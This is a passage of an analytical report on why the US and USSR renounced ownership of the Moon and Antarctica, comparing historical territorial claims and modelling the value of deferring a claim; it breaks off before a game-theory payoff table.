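A country also cannot acquire territory "by means of use or occupation". This rules out claims based on settlement, which Hughes had left open. A country could keep people at a lunar base for fifty years and still not own the ground beneath it. It would keep ownership of the base and jurisdiction over it under Article VIII, and it could stay there because Article I makes space free for all states to explore and use.

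The last words, "or by any other means", cover any method the list leaves out. A state could not rely on discovery, on buying land from another state, or on adopting a citizen's claim, as the United States once considered doing with the claims from Lincoln Ellsworth's flights over Antarctica.

### Washington's reasons

Fear of a Soviet claim is the best-documented American motive, at least for 1958. A ban would protect the United States if it lost the race to the Moon, though it would also give up whatever it might have claimed by winning. By 1966 the State Department was arguing more broadly that claims by any country would limit access for all. Its hurry to finish the treaty before a landing fits what Eisenhower had said in 1960, since a country that already had people on the Moon would have something to lose by signing.

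Satellite overflight explains the principle that space is free for all better than it explains the ban on owning the Moon. If states had owned the space above their territory as they owned the air, the Soviet Union could have treated American reconnaissance satellites as trespassers. Washington therefore had a strong interest in keeping orbits free of sovereignty, but it could do that without renouncing the Moon. In 1966, the American draft left out orbits, and the Soviets wanted them included. By then the two resolutions had already established the principle that mattered for satellites.

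Defending a lunar claim would have been enormously expensive, but the evidence that this influenced officials is indirect. Under Krueger's standard, a claimant would have had to keep people on the Moon and be able to exclude others. The *Chicago Tribune* doubted that a military installation there would gain anything. The historian Walter McDougall later mocked diplomats for celebrating as though, without a treaty, rival crews "armed with flags, ray guns, and theodolites" would have fought a colonial war on the Moon. He seems to have thought the treaty ruled out something neither country was going to attempt. That may be true of the 1960s, but the treaty has no end date, and the State Department was trying to prevent disputes that a landing might start later.

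Opinion in newly independent countries also mattered. Between 1958 and 1967 the United Nations grew from 82 members to 123, and most of the new members had recently been colonies. American and Soviet officials wanted to head off what they considered unsound proposals from poorer countries, so both put language about benefiting all countries into their draft treaties. Brazil got that language moved from the preamble into Article I, where it had more legal weight. President William Tubman of Liberia went much further and called for a moratorium of up to ten years on space exploration.

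These countries changed Article I more than Article II, because both drafts already banned ownership when they started work on them. But they may have influenced the superpowers earlier and less directly. Buono notes that NASA depended on land, labour and facilities in dozens of foreign countries, many of them poor, to track and recover its spacecraft. Officials may have considered that claiming the Moon might make some of those countries less willing to help, though this is a guess.

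Buono himself puts more weight on ideas, arguing that the treaty drew on decades of writing in which engineers, novelists and lawyers imagined space as a place to keep free of war and empire. In 1932 the Czechoslovak lawyer Vladimir Mandl, who wrote the first book on space law, expected state power to end somewhere above the Earth. Andrew Haley, an American lawyer, wanted space law to avoid repeating the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru. In 1961 the Inter-American Bar Association adopted a "Magna Carta of Space" that would have made celestial bodies the common property of all people.

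The political scientist Everett Dolman takes nearly the opposite view, seeing the treaty as a slick manoeuvre that gained time for the United States and checked Soviet expansion. The policy papers of 1958 and 1959 fit Dolman's view better, because the officials who wrote them discussed free use alongside reconnaissance, prestige and Soviet claims. Buono's account instead helps explain why a ban seemed such a natural solution and met so little resistance once a president had proposed it.

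### What is known about Moscow's reasons

The Soviet Union's actions are well documented. Its scientists and its leader disclaimed ownership in 1959, it voted for both resolutions, and its 1966 draft contained the ban. It is much less clear what its leaders said to one another about ownership. Buono reconstructs their views mainly from negotiating positions, which show what Soviet diplomats asked for but not always why.

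One plausible Soviet motive was fear that Americans would land first. In 1966 the Soviet Union was secretly preparing a crewed landing and could not be sure of getting there first. In 1971, after Americans had landed and no Soviet cosmonaut had, Moscow proposed a further treaty under which no state, organisation or person could own the Moon's surface or subsoil. A country that has fallen behind has good reason to want such a rule. But fear of losing the race cannot be the whole explanation, because Khrushchev had disclaimed ownership when his country was ahead.

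Propaganda is another likely motive. By renouncing the Moon, Soviet leaders could present themselves to the new members of the United Nations as opponents of colonialism without giving up any land they held. Khrushchev's remarks about capitalist psychology support this interpretation.

Soviet policy on the Moon also resembled Soviet policy in Antarctica. In both places Moscow opposed exclusive titles, insisted on equal standing and kept its freedom to operate. Gromyko's fear of discrimination over tracking stations resembled the Soviet refusal to let other countries decide Antarctica's future. The simplest explanation is that Moscow cared more about access than ownership, but this is an inference, and this report cites no Soviet document comparable to the American policy of 1958 to support it.

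### No basis of claim to keep

The negotiators of the Outer Space Treaty borrowed from the Antarctic Treaty but left out its most important compromise. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty preserves existing claims and bases of claim, so the United States can still cite Wilkes's sightings. The Outer Space Treaty has no such provision, so the Soviet Union kept no rights from Luna 2 and the United States could acquire none from Apollo. A member can leave the treaty, but it would have no preserved claim to revive.

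The powers had less to protect in space than in Antarctica. Americans had spent more than a century building a case for claiming Antarctica, and seven other governments would not have signed a treaty that cancelled their claims there. Nobody had announced a claim to the Moon, and the only possible basis for one was very recent.

An Antarctic-style freeze on claims would also have put the United States at a disadvantage. When the General Assembly voted in December 1961, only a Soviet spacecraft had reached the Moon, so a clause preserving past acts would have preserved a Soviet advantage. In Antarctica, the same kind of clause protected the long American record there. There is no sign that officials openly made this calculation, but it may help explain why Washington dropped the 1958 reservation so easily.

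The Senate's votes show how differently Americans regarded the two places. In 1960, 21 senators voted against the Antarctic Treaty. None voted against the Outer Space Treaty, although it required a much more complete renunciation. The doubts senators raised at the hearings were about security. According to Buono, they asked whether the treaty would expose American reconnaissance satellites, whether Americans could inspect a Soviet Moon base, and whether the Soviets could hide nuclear weapons in orbit.

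### A flag without a claim

Two years later NASA had to decide how astronauts could plant a flag without seeming to claim the Moon. On 25 February 1969 its acting administrator, Thomas Paine, appointed a Committee on Symbolic Activities for the First Lunar Landing, chaired by Willis Shapley. According to Platoff, the committee was instructed to present the landing as a step forward for all mankind that the United States had accomplished, and to avoid any impression that the country was "taking possession of the moon" in violation of the treaty.

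The committee considered several possibilities, including a United Nations flag and a set of miniature flags of all nations. It asked the Smithsonian Institution, the Library of Congress, congressional committees and others for advice. The most common suggestion was an American flag, according to NASA's *Flag Day*, and the committee recommended only that flag. Small flags of the UN's member countries and the American states would travel in the lunar module and be brought back to give as gifts.

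To balance the flag, the committee proposed a plaque recording that men from the planet Earth had first set foot on the Moon in July 1969 and ending, "We came in peace for all mankind." The plaque's first design showed an American flag, which NASA replaced with the Earth's two hemispheres.

Robert Michel, a Republican congressman from Illinois, called the idea of planting any flag but the American one on the Moon "a travesty and a double cross". Other members argued that American taxpayers had paid for the landing and American astronauts were taking the risks. Buono treats the choice of flag as essentially Congress's decision, but by Platoff's chronology it was NASA's. The agency told members of Congress on 10 June that it would raise the American flag, and the House added a flag rule to NASA's funding bill the same day. The rule became law only in November, four months after Neil Armstrong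 and Buzz Aldrin planted the flag on 20 July. However, NASA knew that Congress controlled its budget, so it may have been acting on what it expected Congress to insist on.

The rule is section 8 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-119* (1969). On Apollo landings, and on later crewed landings that the US government paid for entirely, astronauts could plant the flag of the United States "and no other flag". The law described this as a symbolic gesture of national pride and not "a declaration of national appropriation by claim of sovereignty". Congress took the wording about appropriation from Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. House negotiators explained that the law did not require a new flag on every landing. A congressman pointed out that foreign partners had contributed to Apollo, so the rule might not have applied even to those landings.

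No government formally protested that the flag was an illegal claim, and under Article II it could not have established a valid one. The flag was ordinary nylon and cost $5.50. It probably did not stand for long, as Aldrin said he saw it fall when the lunar module took off.

The next American crew to land on the Moon will plant another flag, which will give the United States no more title than the first one did. On 4 July 2026 President Trump presented astronauts with a flag that had flown over the Capitol, and Harrison Schmitt, who landed on the Moon with Apollo 17 in 1972, accepted it. collectSPACE's *NASA astronauts will plant Capitol-flown flag on next moon landing* (2026) identifies the planned mission as Artemis IV, which is to land near the Moon's south pole no earlier than late 2028. Platoff thought in 1993 that a return to the Moon would probably involve foreign partners and so fall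 outside the 1969 rule. If that is right, planting the flag is a choice rather than a legal requirement.

### Did the United States give up anything it wanted?

In the years after Sputnik, Air Force generals such as Homer Boushey and Thomas Power wanted a military base on the Moon. They believed that weapons there would be safe from attack from Earth and would deter the Soviet Union. The Outer Space Treaty ruled out such a base by banning military bases on celestial bodies. But the generals wanted the base for its military use, and the United States could have had one without owning the Moon, much as the US Navy operates in Antarctica on land it does not own.

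By 1967 the military leadership no longer objected. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that the treaty would not stop American military activity in space. He expected that activity to increase, partly because the United States would need more reconnaissance to check that the Soviets were obeying the treaty. His support was a change from 1958, when the chiefs had asked Eisenhower to claim part of Antarctica.

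The US government was also interested in lunar minerals. From 1962 NASA convened a yearly working group on resources beyond Earth, and from 1965 the Bureau of Mines studied how to get water and air out of Moon rock and build shelters for miners. Westinghouse and other companies designed drills. In 1964 Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, said the Moon and nearby planets might offer returns far greater than the cost of exploring them.

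Hardly any of this required owning land on the Moon. The researchers expected to use lunar materials in space, because bringing them back to Earth would cost too much. One research director at the Bureau of Mines said that even pure platinum would not be worth bringing back. As American officials read the treaty, it let the United States go anywhere on the Moon and use what it found there. The United States gave up the power to keep others out, but in 1969 there was hardly anyone to exclude.

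Americans did resist when they thought a treaty threatened their use of the Moon's resources. A Soviet proposal of 1971, much rewritten in negotiation, became the Moon Agreement of 1979, which called those resources the "common heritage of mankind". Many developing countries took this to mean that everyone owned the resources and should share the benefits. Aerospace companies and the L-5 Society, a group that promoted space settlement, campaigned against the agreement in Washington. By December 1980 a third of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had opposed it in writing, and no president has sent it to the Senate.

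Charles Sheffield, president of the American Astronautical Society, predicted that future generations would consider ratification more important than the Louisiana Purchase or the purchase of Alaska, but with the United States as the loser this time. In 1967, no senator had voted against giving up the right to own the Moon.

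## When did the same powers take territory, and when was access enough?

Before they renounced the Moon, the United States had taken islands and seabed elsewhere, and the Soviet Union had taken land too. Comparing what the two powers took with what they left alone helps to show which of their reasons for restraint mattered. Their decisions on Antarctica and the Moon suggest six:

1. Low or unknown value: nobody could say what Antarctica's minerals were worth.
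2. Cost of holding: stations, ships and aircraft cost far more than a proclamation.
3. A rival already in place: by 1958 only force could have removed the Soviets from Antarctica.
4. Counterclaims: an American claim would probably have set off others.
5. Access without ownership: both powers could work where they liked without owning the land.
6. Standing with allies and neutral states: a claim could offend friends or put off newly independent countries.

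If one of these reasons kept the powers from claiming Antarctica and the Moon, it should be missing, or at least weaker, in the cases where they did take territory.

### Guano islands, 1856

In the 1850s American farmers wanted guano, dried seabird droppings that made excellent fertiliser. Peru controlled almost all of the supply. The US Navy's orders of 1855 called the Peruvian price "a heavy tax", according to *The Pacific Guano Islands* (O'Donnell, 1993). A new American company hoped to sell guano at $35 a ton when Peruvian guano cost more than $50.

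The United States first considered taking islands that already belonged to another country. In 1852 Secretary of State Daniel Webster briefly thought of annexing Peru's Lobos Islands, and the navy had orders to protect Americans digging there. The dispute brought the two countries close to war, and the United States backed down.

Congress then passed the Guano Islands Act of 18 August 1856 to cover islands that nobody owned. The act is still law, and its terms are in the U.S. Code's *Guano Islands* (2023). If an American found guano on an island, occupied it peaceably and showed that neither another government nor its citizens held it, the president could treat the island as "appertaining to the United States". Congress could give the discoverer the exclusive right to dig there, and the president could send the army or navy to protect that right. The United States did not have to keep the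 island once the guano was gone.

The first draft of the bill used the words "territory" and "sovereignty", the legal historian Christina Duffy Burnett says in an interview, *Islands and the Law* (Najafi and Burnett, 2010). Some members of Congress suspected a plan for overseas colonies, so the sponsors replaced both words with "appertaining", which had no settled meaning in this context. Americans secured more than seventy islands under the act by Burnett's count, or about a hundred according to O'Donnell.

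Hardly any of the six reasons applied to the guano islands. Companies paid for the ships and the digging, the islands were empty, and the law excluded any that another country held. People knew that guano was valuable, but not always how much a particular island was worth. In 1856 the navy sent Commodore William Mervine to inspect Baker Island. Bad weather kept him from landing, but he still reported that it had no guano worth shipping. The government later sent another officer to take possession of Baker Island and Jarvis Island, which is about a thousand miles further east, if no conflicting claims appeared.

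Open access would not have satisfied the guano companies, because anyone could land on an unowned island and dig, and whatever one crew removed was lost to the next. The American Guano Company told the Senate that raising a flag or landing now and then was not enough, and asked for annexation. Americans hurried because they feared other claimants. When France proclaimed its ownership of Clipperton Island, west of Mexico, newspapers complained that Washington should have announced its own claims sooner.

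### Arctic islands, 1926

In a decree of 15 April 1926, the Soviet government claimed all land between its northern coast and the North Pole, including undiscovered islands. The only exception was land it already recognised as foreign. The claim covered a wedge from about 32 degrees east to about 169 degrees west.

Moscow claimed undiscovered islands without knowing their value, and the presence of foreigners did not stop it either. In 1924 it had used a gunboat to remove an American businessman's party from Wrangel Island, and in 1926 it settled several dozen of its own people there. Norway objected to the decree because Norwegians hunted on Franz Josef Land, but the Soviet Union opened a station there in 1929 and kept the archipelago.

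The Arctic differed from Antarctica in two ways. The islands lay off the Soviet coast, so foreign access was itself a danger, and open access for everyone would have increased it. The claim was also unlikely to start a scramble for the same land, because Canada had announced a similar claim to the islands north of its own coast the year before, and the two claims did not overlap. The Soviet Union also had little standing to lose, since the United States did not recognise its government until 1933. These reasons are inferred from what Moscow did, as are those for its policy in Antarctica.

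### The continental shelf, 1945

On 28 September 1945 President Truman proclaimed that the United States regarded the resources of the seabed off its coasts as "appertaining to the United States, subject to its jurisdiction and control". The guano act had used the same language. The proclamation covered the continental shelf, the shallow seabed that extends from the coast to where the sea floor drops away. The water above remained high seas, where any ship could sail.

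Truman explained in his proclamation that the world needed new sources of oil, that geologists believed there was some under the continental shelf, and that technology would soon make it possible to extract. In 1947 a company drilled the first productive well out of sight of land, in the Gulf of Mexico. An oil company won't pay for a platform unless it has secure rights to one spot for years, so a general freedom to drill would have been worth little to it.

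Mexico issued its own proclamation within about a month, and Argentina did so in 1946. In 1947 Chile and Peru went further and claimed the sea itself out to 200 nautical miles. The United States rejected these wider claims, and Peru and Ecuador later seized American tuna boats that ignored them.

But the United States kept its shelf even though other governments copied its claim. Each government claimed the seabed off its own coast, and in the spring of 1958, weeks after the National Security Council decided against an Antarctic claim, a UN conference in Geneva adopted a convention recognizing that right for every coastal state. An American claim in Antarctica would have had a different effect because it would have covered land that other governments also wanted.

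### Greenland, 2026

The United States has had forces in Greenland since the Second World War without owning it. In April 1941, while Germany occupied Denmark, the Danish envoy in Washington agreed to American bases. An official statement, reproduced by the online archive ibiblio, described American policy as "defending for Denmark her sovereignty over Greenland". In 1946 Truman secretly offered $100 million for the island. Denmark refused, and in 1951 the two countries signed a defence agreement instead.

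Brookings' *What follows President Trump's decision to step back* (2026) describes the 1951 terms as essentially carte blanche for the American military. The United States once ran fifty installations in Greenland but chose to give up all except Pituffik, a base in the northwest.

In January 2026 President Trump threatened to annex Greenland by purchase or force. He acknowledged to the *New York Times* that the 1951 agreement already let him build bases, but said that ownership was "psychologically needed for success", according to RTÉ's *Trump's Greenland confession exposes his real motives*. In a longer extract printed by Israel Hayom (2026), he said that a lease or treaty was not the same as ownership and added, "Maybe another president would feel differently". He also threatened European allies with tariffs and, according to Sutherland (2026) in *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark*,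 suggested that he might take the United States out of NATO.

At Davos on 21 January, Trump ruled out taking Greenland by force, and a few hours later he dropped the tariffs. Brookings mainly credits the prospect of European economic retaliation and a fall in the stock market. The Atlantic Council's *By taking a win on Greenland, Trump set US and allied security* (2026) adds resistance in Denmark and Greenland and unhappiness in Congress. Both explanations are guesses that analysts made within days.

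Trump had not quite given up on ownership. That week he told the *New York Post* that the United States would get sovereignty over the land under its bases (Ma 2026, *Trump backed down from NATO tariffs over Greenland*). McLeary and Detsch (2026) pointed out in *'Old wine in a new bottle'* that the 1951 agreement already contained much of what the two sides were discussing.

The three governments signed a new agreement on 22 September. In the preamble to the Danish Foreign Ministry's text, *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, they reaffirm Denmark's sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. The United States may expand Pituffik and open new defence areas at Narsarsuaq, in the south, and Mestersvig, in the east. It may propose others, which need mutual agreement. If officials cannot settle the details of a proposal within 90 days, it goes to deputy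 ministers and then to ministers.

The United States also gained some power to keep rivals out of Greenland. No country outside NATO may have its own military installations or a lasting military presence there, according to ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026). The agreement has no end date, and an independent Greenland would have to stay in NATO and take on Denmark's obligations. The United States will also have a say over sensitive foreign investments, according to Percival's *Trump secures Greenland military deal* (2026).

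Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The Danish parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 to none, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026). The agreement takes effect once Denmark formally notifies Washington.

The United States had had access to Greenland without owning it for 75 years, and Trump demanded the island anyway. In January, the backlash he could expect from allies, investors and Congress grew. But the 1951 agreement gave the two sides a basis for a settlement. Trump could get new bases and a ban on his rivals' forces, which covered most of the security case for annexation, and Denmark could keep sovereignty.

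### Crimea, 2014

Russia's seizure of Crimea is harder to reconcile with the idea that access is enough. Russia, the Soviet Union's successor, already based its Black Sea Fleet at Sevastopol under a lease that Ukraine had extended in 2010 to run until 2042. In February 2014 Ukraine's pro-Russian president fled after mass protests. Russian troops took over the peninsula, and Russia annexed it in March.

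After Russia annexed Crimea, President Putin said that NATO's navy might otherwise have ended up in Sevastopol. That may have been a pretext, but Russia's lease on its naval base there depended on Ukraine honouring it, and the new government in Kyiv was hostile. Denmark, by contrast, was an ally that wanted American forces in Greenland. Russia went ahead even though this greatly damaged its standing. In the UN General Assembly, 100 countries voted to uphold Ukraine's borders and 11 voted against.

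### Using the Moon without owning it

Since 2015, American policy on the Moon has been to secure the use of resources without claiming the territory they come from. The Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which President Obama signed that November, entitles American citizens to own, transport, use and sell any space resource they obtain, subject to the country's international obligations. Congress added that the United States was not asserting sovereignty or exclusive rights over any celestial body.

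The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and seven partners signed in October 2020, extend this approach to other countries. China and Russia have not signed, but more than 60 countries now have, according to the Belfer Center's *The New Space Race*.

Under the Accords, a signatory working on the Moon can announce a "safety zone", an area where others' activity might cause harmful interference. It publishes where it is working and what it is doing, and others are supposed to consult it before they operate there. The zone's size should fit the activity, and it should end when the activity does. The signatories also promise to respect everyone's freedom of access under the Outer Space Treaty. No one has yet had to apply these rules to rival bases.

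The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, objects that extraction implies ownership or a right to license it, but Article II of the treaty forbids appropriation by "use" as well as by claim. It also sees no clear legal basis for settling a dispute if the United States and China want overlapping sites. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, make the more practical complaint that the first countries to arrive will tend to take the best places, and later ones will have to work around them. Good places are scarce near the lunar south pole, where ice may lie in dark craters beside a few ridges with almost constant sunlight.

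The signatories reply in the Accords that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Article I of the treaty makes space free for all states to use, and using a material often means consuming it. Supporters compare mining with fishing on the high seas, where crews own their catch even though nobody owns the ocean. The rocks that Apollo astronauts and Soviet probes brought home are a modest precedent, because no government disputed who owned them.

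The reply is convincing for a few kilograms of soil, but much less so for a whole deposit. Fish breed and move around, but the ice in a crater stays where it is and isn't replenished on any useful timescale. A country that kept a safety zone until it had removed all the ice would have taken everything of value there without claiming the crater. The guano act worked similarly, since the United States could abandon an island once its companies had stripped it. But that act let the president use warships to enforce exclusive rights, while under the Accords other operators are only expected to coordinate.

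State practice may settle the argument before lawyers do. The United States, Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates now recognise rights to extracted space resources in their own laws. The Belfer Center notes that NASA has arranged small purchases of lunar soil to build a legal record. A UN working group is still debating whether wider rules are needed.

### The cases against the six reasons

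In the table, "yes" means the reason weighed against taking the territory, even if the government ignored it, and "some" means it did so only partly. The last column gives the outcome.

| Case | 1. Low or unknown value | 2. Cost of holding | 3. Rival in place | 4. Counter-claims | 5. Access without ownership | 6. Standing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, guano islands, 1856 | No | No | No | Some | No | No | Exclusive rights |
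| USSR, Arctic islands, 1926 | Yes | Some | Some | Some | No | No | Sovereignty |
| US, continental shelf, 1945 | No | No | No | Yes | No | Some | Exclusive rights to resources |
| Russia, Crimea, 2014 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Insecure | Yes | Annexation |
| US, Antarctica, 1958 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | No claim, rights reserved |
| USSR, Antarctica, 1950s | Yes | Some | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | No claim, rights reserved |
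| Both, the Moon, 1967 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ownership renounced |
| US, Greenland, 2026 | No | Some | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Bases without title |
| US, lunar resources, since 2015 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Use without title |

Access without ownership (5) best separates the two groups of cases. The powers had it in every case where they went without title, and it was missing or insecure wherever they took territory or exclusive rights. Whether access is enough depends on the use. Scientists at different Antarctic stations can all measure the same weather, but oil that one company takes is no longer available to others. Where one user's gain was another's loss, the powers wanted a right to exclude others, though not always full sovereignty, as when Truman claimed offshore oil but not the sea above it.

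Concern for standing with other countries (6) also holds up as an explanation. It was weak or absent in the three earliest cases, and it probably did more than anything else to stop the annexation of Greenland. Crimea shows that a government can annex territory even when it knows its standing will suffer.

Counterclaims (4) seem to restrain a power only when they would cover the same area as its own claim. After the US proclamation of 1945, many other countries made claims to other areas, and the United States kept everything it had claimed.

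The remaining reasons explain less. The presence of a rival (3) cannot explain the Moon, where there was nobody, and at Wrangel Island a Soviet gunboat easily removed the foreigners. It mattered in Antarctica because the rival was the other superpower. Low value (1) didn't prevent the Arctic decree, and Trump did not get Greenland despite its high value. Uncertainty about a place's value is a reason to delay spending money on it, but it can also be a reason to claim the place before someone else does. Cost (2) restrains only a government that expects to have to defend its claim.

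### Why states forgo annexation

In *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953), John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson argued that Victorian Britain preferred influence to rule, and annexed territory mainly when it could not protect its trade and strategic interests through cooperative local governments. D. C. M. Platt later objected that British officials did much less for British traders in Latin America than this theory requires.

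The theory fits Greenland well, and also Russia's attempt to keep Sevastopol by lease until 2014. Writing about American law, Burnett makes the related point that empires have often extended their power while refusing formal sovereignty, because sovereignty brings obligations. The theory fits Antarctica and the Moon less well because they had no local governments to influence. The two powers instead had to secure access by agreement with each other and with the other interested states.

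In *The Picky Eagle* (2020), Richard Maass argues instead that American leaders turned down territory when they expected annexing it to hurt them at home, above all by bringing in large populations they did not want as fellow citizens. In 1848 the United States took Mexico's thinly settled north and left the more populous south. This is a seventh reason, which we could not have found by studying Antarctica and the Moon because nobody lives there. If anything, his argument implies that Washington should have been more willing than usual to take them. It also fits the guano islands, which were empty, although Congress was nervous about colonies even there.

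Others point to a growing rule against changing borders by force. In *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), Mark Zacher found that about 80 percent of territorial wars before 1945 ended with land changing hands, against about 30 percent afterwards, and he attributed the fall to this rule. Dan Altman is more cautious. He finds in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) that attempts to conquer whole countries have become rare, but that states still seize small areas, especially ones without inhabitants or garrisons, where a quick grab is less likely to start a war.

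A rule about borders helps explain why so many governments supported Denmark, but it barely applies to land that belongs to no state. Altman's pattern implies that empty, undefended land would be the most tempting to take. Neither the rule nor the pattern obviously explains why the United States didn't take the unclaimed sector of Antarctica.

### How much nine cases can decide

The table's nine rows cover at most nine of the 64 possible combinations of the six reasons. The rows are also not independent. The diplomats who drafted the Outer Space Treaty copied parts of the Antarctic Treaty, and the United States seeks lunar resources without claiming territory partly because Article II leaves it no other lawful way. The treaty that banned ownership of the Moon also provided access to it, so access was as much a result of restraint as a cause.

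Timing also complicates the comparison because, apart from Crimea, every case of taking territory in the table happened by September 1945 and every case of restraint came later. Decolonisation, nuclear weapons or Zacher's norm could explain much of the difference attributed here to access.

The conclusion also depends on which cases are chosen, because both powers acquired territory elsewhere. The Soviet Union annexed the Baltic states in 1940 and the Kuril Islands after the war, when its army already occupied them. The United States bought what are now the US Virgin Islands from Denmark in 1917 because it feared that Germany would get a naval base there. According to Brookings, Secretary of State Robert Lansing pressed the Danes by threatening to occupy the islands. Washington was more worried about a rival gaining access than about its own access, and that worry was also part of Trump's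 argument about Greenland.

The table also leaves out the people who made the decisions. The 1951 agreement and the alliance with Denmark were much the same in 2016 as in January 2026, but only Trump turned ownership of Greenland into a crisis, and he has said that another president might not have wanted to own the island.

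## When is it rational to hold back from a claim?

Claiming part of Antarctica would have cost the United States money and provoked its rivals, but waiting might have let another country take the land. Economists have studied a similar trade-off in firms deciding when to make an investment they can't undo, and much of their reasoning also applies to governments deciding whether to claim territory.

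### The value of waiting

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a firm that can build a widget factory for $800. The factory would make one widget a year forever and cost nothing to run. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent.

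If the firm builds the $800 factory today, its expected sales are worth $1,100 in today's money, for an expected profit of $300. Under the usual business-school rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs, it should build. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today. The extra $86 is the option value, the value of postponing a decision until more is known. It comes from avoiding the case where the firm has spent $800 on a factory and widgets sell for only $50.

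Waiting is rational only if the firm cannot get its money back once it builds and can still build later. If the choice were now or never, the firm should build now. It should also build now if the factory cost less than $642, because the sales lost by waiting would outweigh the protection against a bad year. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that a firm should invest only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) points out that this information will never be complete, so a firm that waited for certainty would never build.

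*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) applies the same reasoning to governments. Suppose a government is considering a canal through Everglades National Park. Building it would permanently damage the park's ecology, but the government can reverse a decision to defer at any time. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

Territorial claims have a similar asymmetry. A government can announce a claim quickly, but withdrawing it is hard, as Chile's foreign minister told the American ambassador in 1948. A government that has only reserved its rights can still claim later, as long as nobody else has taken the land. Waiting is worth most when the benefits of a claim are unclear, as they were when Eisenhower asked what the United States would get from Antarctic claims in return for their cost and nobody could tell him.

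The margin can be large. In McDonald and Siegel's model the value of a project drifts up and down at random, and the firm should invest once the value reaches b/(b − 1) times the cost, where b is the positive solution of

½σ²b(b − 1) + αb = ρ + λ

Here α is the expected growth rate of the project's value, σ² is the variance of that growth, ρ is the interest rate and λ is the yearly chance that the project suddenly becomes worthless. For a project with no expected growth, a variance of 0.02 (so its value typically moves by about 14 percent a year), an interest rate of 2 percent and no risk of sudden loss, b is 2, and the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

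The last term in the formula, λ, is the chance each year that the prize disappears, which is the closest the formula comes to including a rival. If λ is 4 percent, b rises to 3 and the firm should act when benefits are 1.5 times the cost. At 10 percent, the threshold falls to 1.33. The risk of losing the prize therefore shortens the wait, but the firm still has a reason to wait. However, λ stays the same whatever the firm does, whereas a rival government may claim land because it thinks someone else is about to.

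### A small model of a claim

This model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A piece of land is worth H with probability p, and otherwise nothing. A power that claims the land spends c and, with probability t, provokes a conflict in which it loses K. Even after claiming the land, it loses it with probability s. A power that waits spends r to keep up a presence, such as a research station, and a rival takes the land with probability q.

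Claiming is then worth pH(1 − s) − c − tK on average, and waiting is worth pH(1 − q) − r. Waiting is better when

pH(q − s) < c − r + tK

The left side is the expected value of the land that the power would keep from rivals by claiming it. The right side is how much more it costs to claim than to wait. In all three cases below, s is 0.1, c is 10, r is 2, t is 0.5 and K is 20.

| | Poor land | Rich land | Rich land with a treaty |
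|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the land is valuable (p) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Value if it is (H) | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of losing it by waiting (q) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Value saved by claiming, pH(q − s) | 4 | 1,260 | −90 |
| Extra cost of claiming, c − r + tK | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Payoff from claiming | −2 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Payoff from waiting | 12 | 358 | 1,708 |
| Better choice | Wait | Claim | Wait |

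The poor land resembles Antarctica as Eisenhower's advisers saw it, probably worthless but with a small chance of holding something valuable. Waiting is clearly better, and the risk of losing the land to a rival hardly changes that. Even if a rival were certain to take the land, the power would only be indifferent between claiming and waiting, because the claim would cost about as much as the land was worth.

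With the rich land, the rival matters a great deal. The power should claim whenever q is above 0.11, which is barely more than the risk of losing the land after claiming it. The costs of claiming are too small to change this. Fear of a conflict could justify waiting only if the conflict would cost more than 2,500, which is more than the land is worth.

In the third case a treaty cuts q to 0.05. A government is now more likely to lose the land by claiming it than by waiting, because other governments contest claims. The treaty therefore changes the decision, even though the land is as valuable as before. A real treaty would probably also make a claim harder to justify, since a government would have to break or leave the treaty first.

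All of this depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. In the model, a power that waits and keeps the land open gets its full value without ever claiming it. That was roughly true in Antarctica, where both superpowers worked wherever they liked. Suppose instead that the power can't use the land until it owns it. It waits, learns whether the land is valuable and then claims it if it is, with the same costs and the same risk of losing it afterwards. Waiting is then worth

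p(1 − q)[H(1 − s) − c − tK] − r

Holding back is then worth about 9 for the poor land, still better than the −2 from claiming at once. For the rich land without a treaty it is worth about 318, still far less than the 1,600 from claiming. With a treaty it is worth about 1,520, which is now also less than 1,600, so the power should claim the rich land at once. A treaty that only keeps rivals from claiming is not enough to make waiting the better choice, because the power would still have to make a risky claim of its own later. The treaty also has to let everyone use the land, which fits the earlier finding that the powers did without title where they had access.

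In the same variation, claiming the poor land today has a negative expected value, but reserving the right to claim it later is worth about 9. This is because the government would pay for a claim only in the rare case where the land turned out to be valuable and nobody else had taken it. A government that looked only at the costs and benefits of claiming today would miss this value. American officials reasoned much like this when they declined to claim Antarctica but refused to give up the right to claim it later.

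The third case fits the Moon better than option value, which cannot explain it in the same way because the Outer Space Treaty ended both powers' right to claim. Each power gave up its right in exchange for a lower chance that the other would take the Moon, and both kept the freedom to use it.

### If the other side holds back too

The chance of losing land by waiting depends largely on whether the rival makes a claim, and the rival faces the same choice. Two standard games model this situation. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by claiming, whether or not the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. The table lists power A's payoff first and power B's second.

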